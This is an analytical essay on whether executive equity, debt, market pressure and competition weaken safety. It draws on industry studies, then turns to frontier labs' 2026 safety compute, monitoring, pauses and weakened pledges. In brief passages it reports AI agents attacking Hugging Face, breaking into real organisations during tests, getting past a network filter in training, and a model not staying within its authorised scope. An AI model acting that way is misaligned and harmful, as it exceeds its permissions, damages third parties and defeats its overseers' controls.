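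Polborn's model would be hard to defend if labs that compete closely kept very different precautions for years. In the model, careful labs copy the least careful one, so their testing times and safeguards should converge soon after a reckless newcomer catches up. If they don't, either motives matter more than he allows or the careful labs are accepting a disadvantage that his basic model leaves out. However, only a few labs have reached the frontier, so one unusual founder could change the result of any such comparison.

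## What other industries show about ownership, pay and safety

Five labs are too few for statistics, but researchers who study older industries can compare recalls, injuries, crashes and deaths across hundreds of companies. We can learn from their results whether pay, debt and investors' expectations affect safety, and roughly how much, but we can't use them to predict what a lab will do with a dangerous model.

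### Chief executives' options and shares

A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. If the share price rises, the holder makes a profit, and if it falls, she lets the option lapse and loses nothing. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, asked whether chief executives paid in options make more mistakes with their products. They followed 386 chief executives of listed companies that make food, personal care products, drugs and medical devices from 2004 to 2011. They compared the proportion of each executive's pay that came as options, averaged over two years, with recalls in the following year. Companies that gave a larger proportion of pay as options were more likely to have a recall and had more of them.

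Founders seem to have been an exception. Adam Wowak told Gilroy (2015), in a university release, that founders were "more or less immune" from the effect of options, perhaps because they care more about protecting their companies than about large payouts. *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages* (Morgenson, 2015) instead reports that companies run by their founders had fewer recalls. The difference matters for AI because being less sensitive to options wouldn't make founders safer than other chief executives, nor would it show how they respond to owning shares, which is what AI founders mostly have.

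The study's main weakness is that companies have some choice over whether to issue a recall, so one with no recalls may have safe products or may be leaving faulty ones on sale. Another study, described by Carrier Management (2022), found that recalls are 77% more likely in roughly the first three years of a chief executive's tenure. New leaders may find it easier to admit to a predecessor's mistakes. Since the link between options and recalls was also strongest for new chief executives, some of it could reflect honesty rather than carelessness.

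*CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties*, by Ujjal Kumar Mukherjee and three co-authors, avoids part of this problem by measuring how long companies took to recall a medical device after learning of a defect. It covers 2,144 recalls by 50 listed companies between 2002 and 2015. Companies whose chief executives owned more of the shares acted more slowly, and the difference was larger for severe defects. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *CEO stock ownership affects medical device recall timing* reports an extra delay of 26 days for a 2% increase in the percentage of shares the chief executive owns. That is a large delay compared with the average of about 90 days between awareness and recall that Carrier Management quotes for companies of this kind.

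Waiting also hurt shareholders, as an extra three weeks nearly doubled the fall in the share price attributable to the recall. A chief executive with a large stake might still wait in the hope of avoiding a recall altogether. The study can't show how often that works, because it includes only devices that companies eventually recalled. Wishful thinking would also explain the delay.

This is the best evidence outside AI for the view that personal wealth makes leaders less careful, because it concerns shares rather than options, and the decision involved is much like withdrawing a released model. But it doesn't give usable numbers for the labs. If the 2% means two percentage points, an Anthropic co-founder's stake of 1.4% would correspond to a delay of about 18 days, and Elon Musk's 46.4% of SpaceX to about 600 days. The second figure is absurd, and the first doesn't account for 1.4% of Anthropic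 being worth far more than 1.4% of most device makers.

Chief executives may also take far fewer risks once their options have risen sharply in value, according to a management study summarised in Chief Executive's *Stock Market's Rise May Be Producing Crop of Very Cautious CEOs*. But the study looked at business risk rather than safety, and a founder who wants to protect a fortune may worry more about losing customers to a rival than about harm to strangers.

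### Companies short of cash

The evidence that a shortage of money harms safety is stronger. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched official injury records from 25,380 American workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009, and compared each workplace with itself in other years. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22% of its assets, injuries per hour worked were 5.6% higher the following year. For a workplace with the average injury rate, that is roughly one more injury a year for every 430 workers. Injuries serious enough to make someone miss a day of work rose by 6.5%.

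Later debt didn't predict earlier injuries, which is evidence against the idea that debt rose because injuries are expensive. But the link between injuries and cash disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time, so they looked for events that gave some companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety. The table shows how much they estimate injuries would fall if a company's yearly cash flow rose by one standard deviation, about 15% of its assets.

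| Event | Companies affected | Fall in injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those with profits abroad | 8.7% | Less certain when the comparison workplaces are in the same industry |
| Credit freeze, 2007–08 | Those with large debts falling due | 11.9% | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Swings in the oil price, 2002–09 | Oil producers, at their non-oil sites | 8.4% | Only 150 workplaces, owned by 19 companies |

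None of the three tests would be convincing alone, and the percentages depend on rough guesses about how much cash each event supplied or removed. But the events affected different companies, so unrelated flaws are unlikely to have pushed all three results in the same direction.

Earlier work by Filer and Golbe found the opposite, that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the earlier work used a small sample and counted violations found by inspectors rather than injuries. A company can cut training or maintenance and hurt people without breaking any rule an inspector checks. Similarly, an AI lab could make its tests less thorough without its auditors noticing, if they check only that the tests took place.

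Pressure from lenders seems to have a similar effect. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that injuries rise after a company breaks a loan condition and its creditors gain more influence over its operations. Some of Anthropic's convertible notes also carry conditions, but missing them mainly raises the company's financing costs and doesn't give Broadcom control of its budget.

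Evidence from airlines concerns a more serious harm. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American carriers from 1957 to 1986. An increase of 7.6 percentage points in an airline's operating margin was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the next year, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. If profits made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 7% of the time. The link was stronger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline with its own record, so it probably doesn't exist only because some airlines have managers who are good at both profits and safety.

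The effect appeared mainly at smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest. Her possible explanations include large airlines' better access to money and closer supervision by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The leading AI labs also have access to money, but no regulator supervises them as closely as the FAA supervises a large airline, so their size is only partly reassuring.

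A boom can also make workplaces less safe. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied American metal mines when world prices changed. Higher prices substantially increased injuries and breaches of safety rules, because the output lost to time spent on precautions was now worth more. But extra cash that didn't make production more valuable reduced injuries.

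For the leading labs in 2026, the mines are a better comparison than the indebted manufacturers. Anthropic has had both money from a share sale, which by analogy should make it easier to be careful, and a surge in demand, which should make it harder. A smaller lab that is running out of money is closer to the companies Cohn and Wardlaw studied.

### Earnings targets and stock market listings

Stock analysts publish forecasts of a company's quarterly profit, and its share price can fall sharply if it misses one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) reports that eBay's share price fell 22% after it missed a forecast by one cent. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, looked for signs that managers cut back on safety to meet forecasts.

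The researchers couldn't see which managers felt pressured, so they used companies that had just met or barely beaten earnings forecasts as a proxy. Their sample contained 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). Injury rates were 5% to 15% higher in periods when a company only just reached its forecast. In a simple comparison, about one worker in 24 was injured each year at these companies and one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. The companies that only just reached their forecasts also had higher workloads and spent unusually little on things managers could easily cut.

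Companies that comfortably beat their forecasts had fewer injuries. If busy periods, rather than efforts to hit a target, were raising injuries along with profits, these companies should have had the most. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports a similar pattern among 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, which had fewer accidents when their profits were far above or far below their goals. A manager certain to miss a target may see no point in cutting corners to reach it. The result for very poor performers is hard to reconcile with Rose's, though the airlines and years differ.

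Attention from analysts isn't always harmful. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, and that managers discuss safety more often on earnings calls when more analysts take part. This attention could discourage visible neglect even if analysts' forecasts still encourage cuts that analysts can't see. A lab's investors would notice a public accident, but they have little way of knowing whether the lab shortened a test.

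Studies that follow workplaces when their owners change suggest that public listing can itself make them less safe. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, find that safety at American coal mines gets much worse under publicly listed owners, mainly in the mines where productivity rises most. They attribute this partly to shareholders knowing less than managers about what happens in the mine, and partly to private owners having closer ties to the local community.

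Private equity funds buy whole companies and usually try to sell them at a profit within several years. When they took listed companies private, injury rates fell by 11% to 15%, according to Terry College of Business' *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*. An early draft, *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2018), found no such fall at companies that were already private, and linked the improvement at listed companies to relief from short-term market pressure.

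These findings should worry Anthropic's new shareholders a little, and OpenAI's future ones too. But the danger at Anthropic is probably smaller than the findings suggest, because its founders can outvote the other shareholders, while managers at most listed companies can lose their jobs if the share price falls.

### Private equity in nursing homes

Buyouts had a much worse effect on patients in American nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that private equity ownership increased patients' mortality by 11%. An earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, put the increase at 10%, or an estimated 20,150 deaths over twelve years. NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* reports that the researchers used records of more than 7 million patients and counted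 deaths during a stay or in the 90 days after it.

The main difficulty was that the new private equity owners admitted healthier patients, so comparing death rates directly would hide some of the harm. The researchers compared the same nursing homes before and after they were sold. They also used the distance between patients' houses and nursing homes, because people tend to choose a nearby home regardless of their health. The distance method works only if people who live near homes owned by private equity aren't sicker for some other reason.

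After private equity firms bought nursing homes, staffing and compliance with care standards declined. The researchers also found that interest payments rose by about 325% and cash fell by about 38%, according to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, a group critical of the industry. Most American nursing homes were already run for profit, which Penn LDI, a health economics institute, says let the researchers separate the effect of private equity from that of an ordinary profit motive. Their result therefore can't show that a profit motive alone endangers patients. It fits better with the view that debt and the owner's need for quick returns harm patients. Frontier labs' backers mostly hold minority stakes and haven't loaded the labs with debt in this way.

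One likely reason private equity makes workers safer but patients less safe is that a company pays for its workers' injuries through lost time, insurance and higher wages. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) also found that companies with larger falls in injuries were more likely to return to the stock market, which suggests that the funds benefited from the improvement. A nursing home loses less when its care gets worse, because frail patients can't easily judge the care or move elsewhere. This explanation is only a guess, since the studies cover different industries, but it matters for AI because misuse would mostly hurt people outside the labs.

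Ownership by a foundation may do less harm to safety. In Denmark, charitable foundations control several large companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg, somewhat as the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his colleagues have found that such companies tend to borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than others. The researchers did not measure injuries or recalls. Lower debt ought to help safety if Cohn and Wardlaw are right, but the benefit may not extend to OpenAI, which needs far more outside money than an established brewer does.

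### From common accidents to rare disasters

Companies in these studies neglected safety even when they bore much of the cost of the resulting harm. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each additional injury costs a company about $99,000, yet employers short of cash still let injuries rise. A lab bears less of the cost of misuse than a factory bears of its workers' injuries, so financial pressure could weaken a lab's precautions against misuse more than a factory's precautions against falls. The two are more comparable when a lab's failures hurt its paying customers.

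Rare disasters are also much harder to study. Rose had 726 yearly records from airlines, averaging 0.165 fatal accidents each, and her estimate for fatal accidents was still imprecise. Five labs would take about 145 years to produce as many records, and hopefully none of those records would include a catastrophe.

Researchers might use smaller AI accidents as a substitute for major ones, but the smaller ones can mislead. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Cohn and Wardlaw note that the US Chemical Safety Board blamed it partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. So the pressures that cause common injuries can also contribute to a disaster. But an independent panel later found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its refineries were safe from this kind of accident. A lab could make the same mistake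 if it treated a decline in harmful answers as proof that its model couldn't help someone carry out a major attack.

Most of the effects in these studies are between 5% and 15%, which would be small for cuts and sprains but large for a catastrophe. If a lab had a 2% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, raising that chance by a tenth would add 0.2 percentage points, or $20 billion in expected damage. Nobody knows whether the effects would be similar for AI. They could be larger because outsiders bear the harm, or smaller because leaders who fear for their own lives take a catastrophe more seriously than factory managers take ordinary injuries.

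Every industry described here also has inspectors or compulsory reporting, yet safety still depended on what employees felt free to disclose. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, studied American states that stopped employers from firing people for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Injuries fell substantially, and the spread of these laws explains 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. Protecting employees who report a shortened test might matter even more at a frontier lab, because outsiders can see much less there than an inspector can see in a factory. OpenAI's old threat to take back departing employees' shares discouraged them from speaking up.

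## What the labs have spent on safety and given up for it

Outsiders learn about safety spending at frontier labs mostly from the labs, which choose what to measure and when to publish it. OpenAI and Anthropic have released some figures on compute and staff, but the two companies measure different things. Delays and withheld products are easier to check, and there were enough of them in 2026 to compare.

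### Compute and staff

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team, Superalignment, which had four years to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and another senior researcher, Jan Leike, led it. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that OpenAI never delivered the 20% and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

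The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes in his model, the promised amount would have been 5% of the total by July 2024 and about 0.3% by July 2026.

Commercial demand is one likely reason for the broken promise, since ChatGPT needed the same chips. Another is the board crisis, in which Sutskever, the team's most senior advocate, voted to fire Altman four months after the promise. He probably had little influence left once Altman returned. We can't tell from outside how much each reason mattered.

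At OpenAI, top executives decide on requests for computing credits, so a research team's compute depends on its standing with them. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) describes how this worked after Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025, when Google's newest model had beaten OpenAI's on independent tests. Ten current and former employees said the company had shifted resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. Researchers who didn't work on language models often got too little compute to test their ideas, or none. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputed this and said that long-term research still took most of the company's compute. The episode shows how quickly a rival's success can change a lab's research budget, though safety research may have lost less than other fields because much of it concerns language models.

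The clearest current figure comes from Anthropic, which reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July 2026 (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the share was 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability research when it helped safety and capability equally. It also notes that some safety research needs people more than compute (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, 2026).

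Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which about two thirds, or $6 billion, went to training, research and other internal work. If 6% of that went to safety, safety's share was very roughly $360 million over six months, or 2% of revenue. This excludes salaries, and the 6% comes from a single week in July, which may not represent the whole period. Anthropic hasn't offered a better number, and its draft prospectus contained about 80 pages of risk factors but no figure for spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic did tell investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled people, and that its returns are unclear.

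In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect its numbers to shift if labs agreed to slow down together. If this means the safety share would rise, Anthropic is admitting that competition keeps that share lower than the company would otherwise choose.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure is easy to confuse with OpenAI's old 20% promise. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that it is 20% on top of the compute for the activity being monitored, not 20% of OpenAI's total compute. If monitored work took up a quarter of a lab's compute, the monitoring would add 5% to the total.

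The monitoring starts with detectors that use little compute, which examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more capable AI agents, which investigate. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever it trains its stronger models by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score) or evaluates them with tools. It monitors all use of its flagship model, Astra.

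Anthropic also screens its internal agents' actions. In August the agents made more than a billion decisions, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. About 50 urgent cases a week reached human reviewers. This is real spending on safety, but a company that lets 30,000 agents work on its own systems would want similar monitoring anyway to protect its code.

Staff figures are even harder to compare. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working weeks the company's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Some of the increase came from new hires and some from researchers who changed fields. But the percentage doesn't show how many people were involved, since a 77% rise could mean going from 50 people to 89 or from 500 to 885.

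Headcounts also leave out much of the work that AI agents now do. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. A small safety team with a generous agent budget may therefore get more done than a larger team without one. Similar figures for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't seem to be public.

Even reliable compute figures would be a poor measure of how much a lab is willing to sacrifice, because a lab can give up compute more easily than time. In Gan's model, halving a lab's research compute adds less than a quarter to the time it needs. By the same logic, giving 6% of its compute to safety might delay a lab by a week or two. Researchers building the next model care a great deal whether a safety team can hold up a release, but may not mind much if it uses some of the chips.

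### What independent reviewers found

Outside experts have graded the labs on their practices rather than their spending. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers nine companies. Seven reviewers graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators, evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 and a survey of the companies. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

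Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of 4, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. Anthropic led in five of the six areas, and OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a wide range of tests and used outside testers. The gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's overall scores is less than half a letter grade. Without each reviewer's scores, nobody outside the institute can tell whether that gap is larger than the differences among reviewers.

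Some of the criticisms concern who can order a delay. The reviewers want OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its internal Safety Advisory Group. They couldn't identify a body at Google DeepMind that could halt a deployment without executives' agreement. They also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They criticised Meta for undermining an otherwise reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

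The index gives companies credit for publishing information, so a lab that tests its models thoroughly and tells nobody would score badly. The Future of Life Institute's summary lists a B+ as the best grade for sharing information. The best grade for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very powerful AI, is a D+, and six of the nine companies failed. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that xAI was one of four companies that didn't answer the survey, so part of its low score may reflect secrecy. Still, outsiders have little reason to assume that a lab takes precautions it won't describe.

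Several reviewers are outspoken critics of the industry, which may have lowered all the grades. This is less likely to have changed the companies' ranking, since the same people graded every company. A more serious limitation is that the reviewers stopped collecting evidence before the summer's accidents and the delays that followed.

### What the labs held back in 2026

The table lists the main cases in which a lab delayed, paused or restricted its work in 2026 and gave safety or security as the reason.

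| Date | Lab | What it did | Trigger | Length | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Limited Mythos to selected partners | Tests showed it could find and exploit unknown software flaws | About two months until a safeguarded version went on sale; the original is still restricted | No figure; revenue more than doubled that quarter |
| August | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release and held its largest planned training run | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face; signs that Astra was a skilled hacker | Two weeks for the pause; the large run restarted on 28 August | Lost training time; about 20% more compute for monitored work |
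| August | Anthropic | Paused its riskier training environments and outside hacking tests; reassigned engineers | Its models had broken into real organisations during tests | Several weeks | No figure |
| September | Meta | Delayed a Muse model | Safety and security concerns, according to Mark Zuckerberg | Unclear | Unclear |
| September | OpenAI | Stopped other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models | An agent got past a network filter during training | Open-ended when announced | No figure |
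| September | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October | In internal tests, it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | Indefinite | No figure |

OpenAI presented its two-week pause in August as a choice. Its announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet higher standards for testing models internally. It used the time to harden its training environments and extend its monitoring. Constantin reported at the time that Anthropic saw no need to pause, but by the end of August Anthropic had disclosed that it had also stopped some training for several weeks. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic paused training only in its riskiest environments.

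Anthropic told investors in October that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). This may be the same model whose training Anthropic later postponed until January.

The US government imposed part of the Mythos restriction. From 12 June until 30 June, it barred Anthropic, on national security grounds, from offering the model to foreigners, so those weeks shouldn't count as a sacrifice by the company.

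Google DeepMind and xAI don't appear in the table. Google first offered its Gemini 4 Argon model to a restricted group, and some weeks later thezvi described it as still in its evaluation period. But companies also stage launches because they are short of chips or want to fix ordinary faults. A lab that delays a model before announcing it may leave no public trace, so labs that talk about their precautions are more likely to appear in the table.

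It is hard to estimate how much any of these delays cost. OpenAI's annualized revenue was no higher at the end of November than two months earlier, and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may be part of the reason. But Anthropic had also released Opus 5.5 in late September, which thezvi considered clearly the best model available, so OpenAI's revenue might not have grown even if it had released Astra. OpenAI continued its research after shelving the model, and by November it was publishing measurements of GPT-6.2 and of a stronger internal model.

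Those measurements were a sacrifice too, though a smaller one. They show how well each model predicts text it hasn't seen, a rough sign of how far a lab's basic training has advanced. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that publishing them would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been willing to lose his OpenAI equity to criticise the company, thanked it for sharing more than Anthropic had. Anthropic had let METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but redacted METR's analysis of what might slow that progress down.

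### The promises the labs dropped

While delaying individual models, the labs also weakened their promises about future ones. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set capability thresholds and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It committed instead to publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports.

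Suppose a six-month lead counts as significant, and the leading lab is four months ahead when it finds that its safeguards fall short. The old rule would require it to stop, but the new one lets it continue. Labs behind it with the same rule could also continue, since they have no lead. With an eight-month lead, the leading lab could spend two months on its safeguards and still be six months ahead. A promise with this condition therefore restrains a lab only when it is well ahead, even though labs have the most reason to neglect safety when the race is close.

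A reasonable argument for the condition is that a pause by one lab might only let less careful competitors take over. A company that believes this should say so instead of leaving in place a promise it expects to break. But a pause by one lab may still do some good, as it does in Gan's main scenario, where the other labs keep racing.

The Future of Life Institute finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the companies made exceptions that depend on what competitors do. OpenAI, for example, said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers called these changes "moving the goalposts" and said they had undermined safety frameworks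 across the industry.

A lab gives up almost nothing by promising to pause when the dangerous models are years away. It gives up more as the models get closer to the threshold, and the labs changed their promises as that was happening. OpenAI's 20% pledge had a similar history. After METR published its findings in November, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If she is right, Anthropic reached that threshold only nine months after giving up its promise to pause.

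Anthropic's prospectus also suggests that a long pause would hurt the company. Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to remain competitive. thezvi thinks the document plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies write prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they emphasise anything that could hurt sales. Even so, the prospectus is hard to reconcile with Dario Amodei's promise on the day of the listing to take as long as safety required.

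Yet Anthropic restricted Mythos less than two months after it weakened its policy to make future restraint optional. The text of a policy therefore doesn't predict a lab's conduct very well, whether the policy is strict or weak.

### Whether profit alone would explain these acts

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's accidents show that the labs respond to accidents, but they are little evidence of what the labs' leaders value. A company that cared only about money would also have stopped some of its work. OpenAI's agents had attacked another business, which could have sued, and regulators and senators were taking an interest. Anthropic had similar reasons to pause in August, after its models had broken into organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

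The 20% spent on monitoring is slightly better evidence because it continues after the publicity has faded. But OpenAI has good commercial reasons to watch agents that might damage its own systems, and the spending will be weaker evidence if the company cuts it once customers and regulators are less worried.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as a gesture that gave up little, because a competitor released a better model the same month. Stavros Gadinis's remark that Anthropic could hold Mythos back because it was leading doesn't apply. Still, a model that exceeds its authority is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and businesses wouldn't want it near their records. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) quotes Trevor Noren, an investment researcher, who thinks the more immediate question about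 misbehaving models is whether the companies can grow. A profit-seeking company might have made the same decision, especially after a summer of bad headlines.

Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos is the best candidate for a sacrifice that profit wouldn't explain. Anthropic acted on test results before the model had hurt anyone, and most of the people it protected weren't its customers. But there are three commercial explanations. Anthropic was ahead, so it lost little by waiting. It was short of computing power and may not have been able to serve a large new model to everyone who wanted it. And calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is. A company that didn't care about safety might have limited the first release for these reasons, though it probably wouldn't have kept the original model restricted after releasing a safer version.

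Meta's delay is the weakest case, because the public evidence for it is Zuckerberg's own statement. He made it in mid-September while suggesting that the industry-wide slowdown Amodei had called for a few days earlier was unnecessary. The delay helped his argument, since it implied that each company could look after safety by itself. It may still have been a serious precaution, but nobody can judge that without knowing which tests the model failed or how long Meta waited.

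Profit explains the retreats more easily than it does the delays. Dropping a promise to pause removes a future cost and has no obvious commercial disadvantage unless customers care about the promise. But an idealist who thinks her lab is the safest would also drop it, to avoid being stuck while a careless rival took the lead. So we can't tell from the change to Anthropic's policy whether its founders had become greedier or just more worried about their competitors.

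### Equity, mission, money or accidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back a flagship model in 2026 and stopped some training after accidents. Anthropic's first restriction lasted longer than OpenAI's first pause, but OpenAI went further in September. If founders' equity had a strong effect, the two companies' behavior should have differed more. These decisions don't suggest that Altman's lack of shares made OpenAI more careful. The comparison is a poor test, though, because Greg Brockman and the employees of both companies hold a lot of equity.

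The safety index seems to support the wealth view more. Of the labs whose leaders' stakes are public, OpenAI's leader has the smallest percentage, followed by Anthropic's, Meta's and SpaceX's. The index ranks Anthropic first, OpenAI second, Meta fourth and xAI seventh, so the labs with the largest stakes did worst, and only the top two are out of the order the wealth view predicts. But four of the 24 possible orders fit that view at least this well, so chance alone would produce such a good fit one time in six. The leaders also rank in the same order by voting control as by stake, so even a perfect fit couldn't show which of the two mattered.

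The scores partly track the labs' stated missions. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which have the three highest scores, all began with founders who talked about the dangers of advanced AI. But Musk has talked about those dangers too, and xAI received a failing grade. The reviewers also grade published policies and research, and labs with a public mission tend to publish a lot of both, so the index may partly measure how much a lab writes about safety.

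Most of the known delays came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on investors. This doesn't fit the simple version of the capital view, under which Google and Meta should find it easiest to wait because they can pay for AI out of their other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been able to wait because they had recently raised so much money, or they may have had the models that most needed holding back. None of the labs in these cases was running out of money, so the cases can't show how a lab in that position would behave.

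With so few labs, an explanation can easily seem to work by chance. Suppose equity, mission, finances and accidents are all irrelevant, and each has a one-in-six chance of matching the ranking as closely as equity does. If the four are independent of one another, at least one will match that closely about 52% of the time.

Following one lab over time gives somewhat better evidence, because its founders and legal form stay the same. Anthropic had the same seven founders and the same stated mission when it promised to pause in 2023 and when it withdrew the promise in 2026. In between, its competitors became stronger, its bills grew far larger, and its valuation rose from about $4 billion to $380 billion, so its founders had much more to lose from a pause. Each of these changes would have given Anthropic a reason to withdraw the promise, and one company's history isn't enough to tell how much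 each one mattered.

Recent accidents match the timing of the delays better than anything else does. Three of the six cases in the table came soon after an accident or a breach during training, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after a summer with many such incidents. Mythos is the clear exception. At OpenAI, where neither Altman's stake nor the Foundation's control had changed, the time researchers spent on safety grew faster after the Hugging Face attack than before it. But the models were also becoming more capable during those months. OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face because they had become good at hacking, and they would have needed closer monitoring even without the attack.

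## Whether new entrants have sped up AI development

Many people think new competitors make established AI labs release sooner, test less and spend more, whereas accidents have made OpenAI and Anthropic stop some of their work for weeks at a time. Enough new competitors have appeared since 2015 to check what the established labs did after each one arrived, but it is much harder to tell what those labs would have done without the new competition.

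### From OpenAI's founding to ChatGPT

Google had the strongest AI research of any company after it bought DeepMind in January 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than google to do it first". They and several others founded OpenAI that December as a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity without having to earn a return.

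Google's first reaction seems to have been about pay. On the day of the announcement, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and he proposed raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Google's research shows no sign of similar urgency. DeepMind kept working on the game of Go and then moved on to protein structures, and in 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on that design.

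By the end of 2021 Google had language models about as good as OpenAI's. The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into a single score. Google's GLaM (December 2021) scores 109 and OpenAI's InstructGPT (January 2022) scores 105. Google's PaLM (April 2022) scores 115 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scores 119. The margins of error are too wide to tell which company was ahead. Epoch AI lists both Google models as unreleased, while OpenAI sold access to its models.

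OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's management declared a "code red". Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. The New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept and to speed up its reviews. According to Bloomberg, the head of Google's responsible AI work overruled members of her team who had concluded that Bard wasn't ready and could cause harm. She said she had told senior managers about the risks, and they chose to launch Bard as an experiment. In April, Google merged its two main AI research groups into Google DeepMind.

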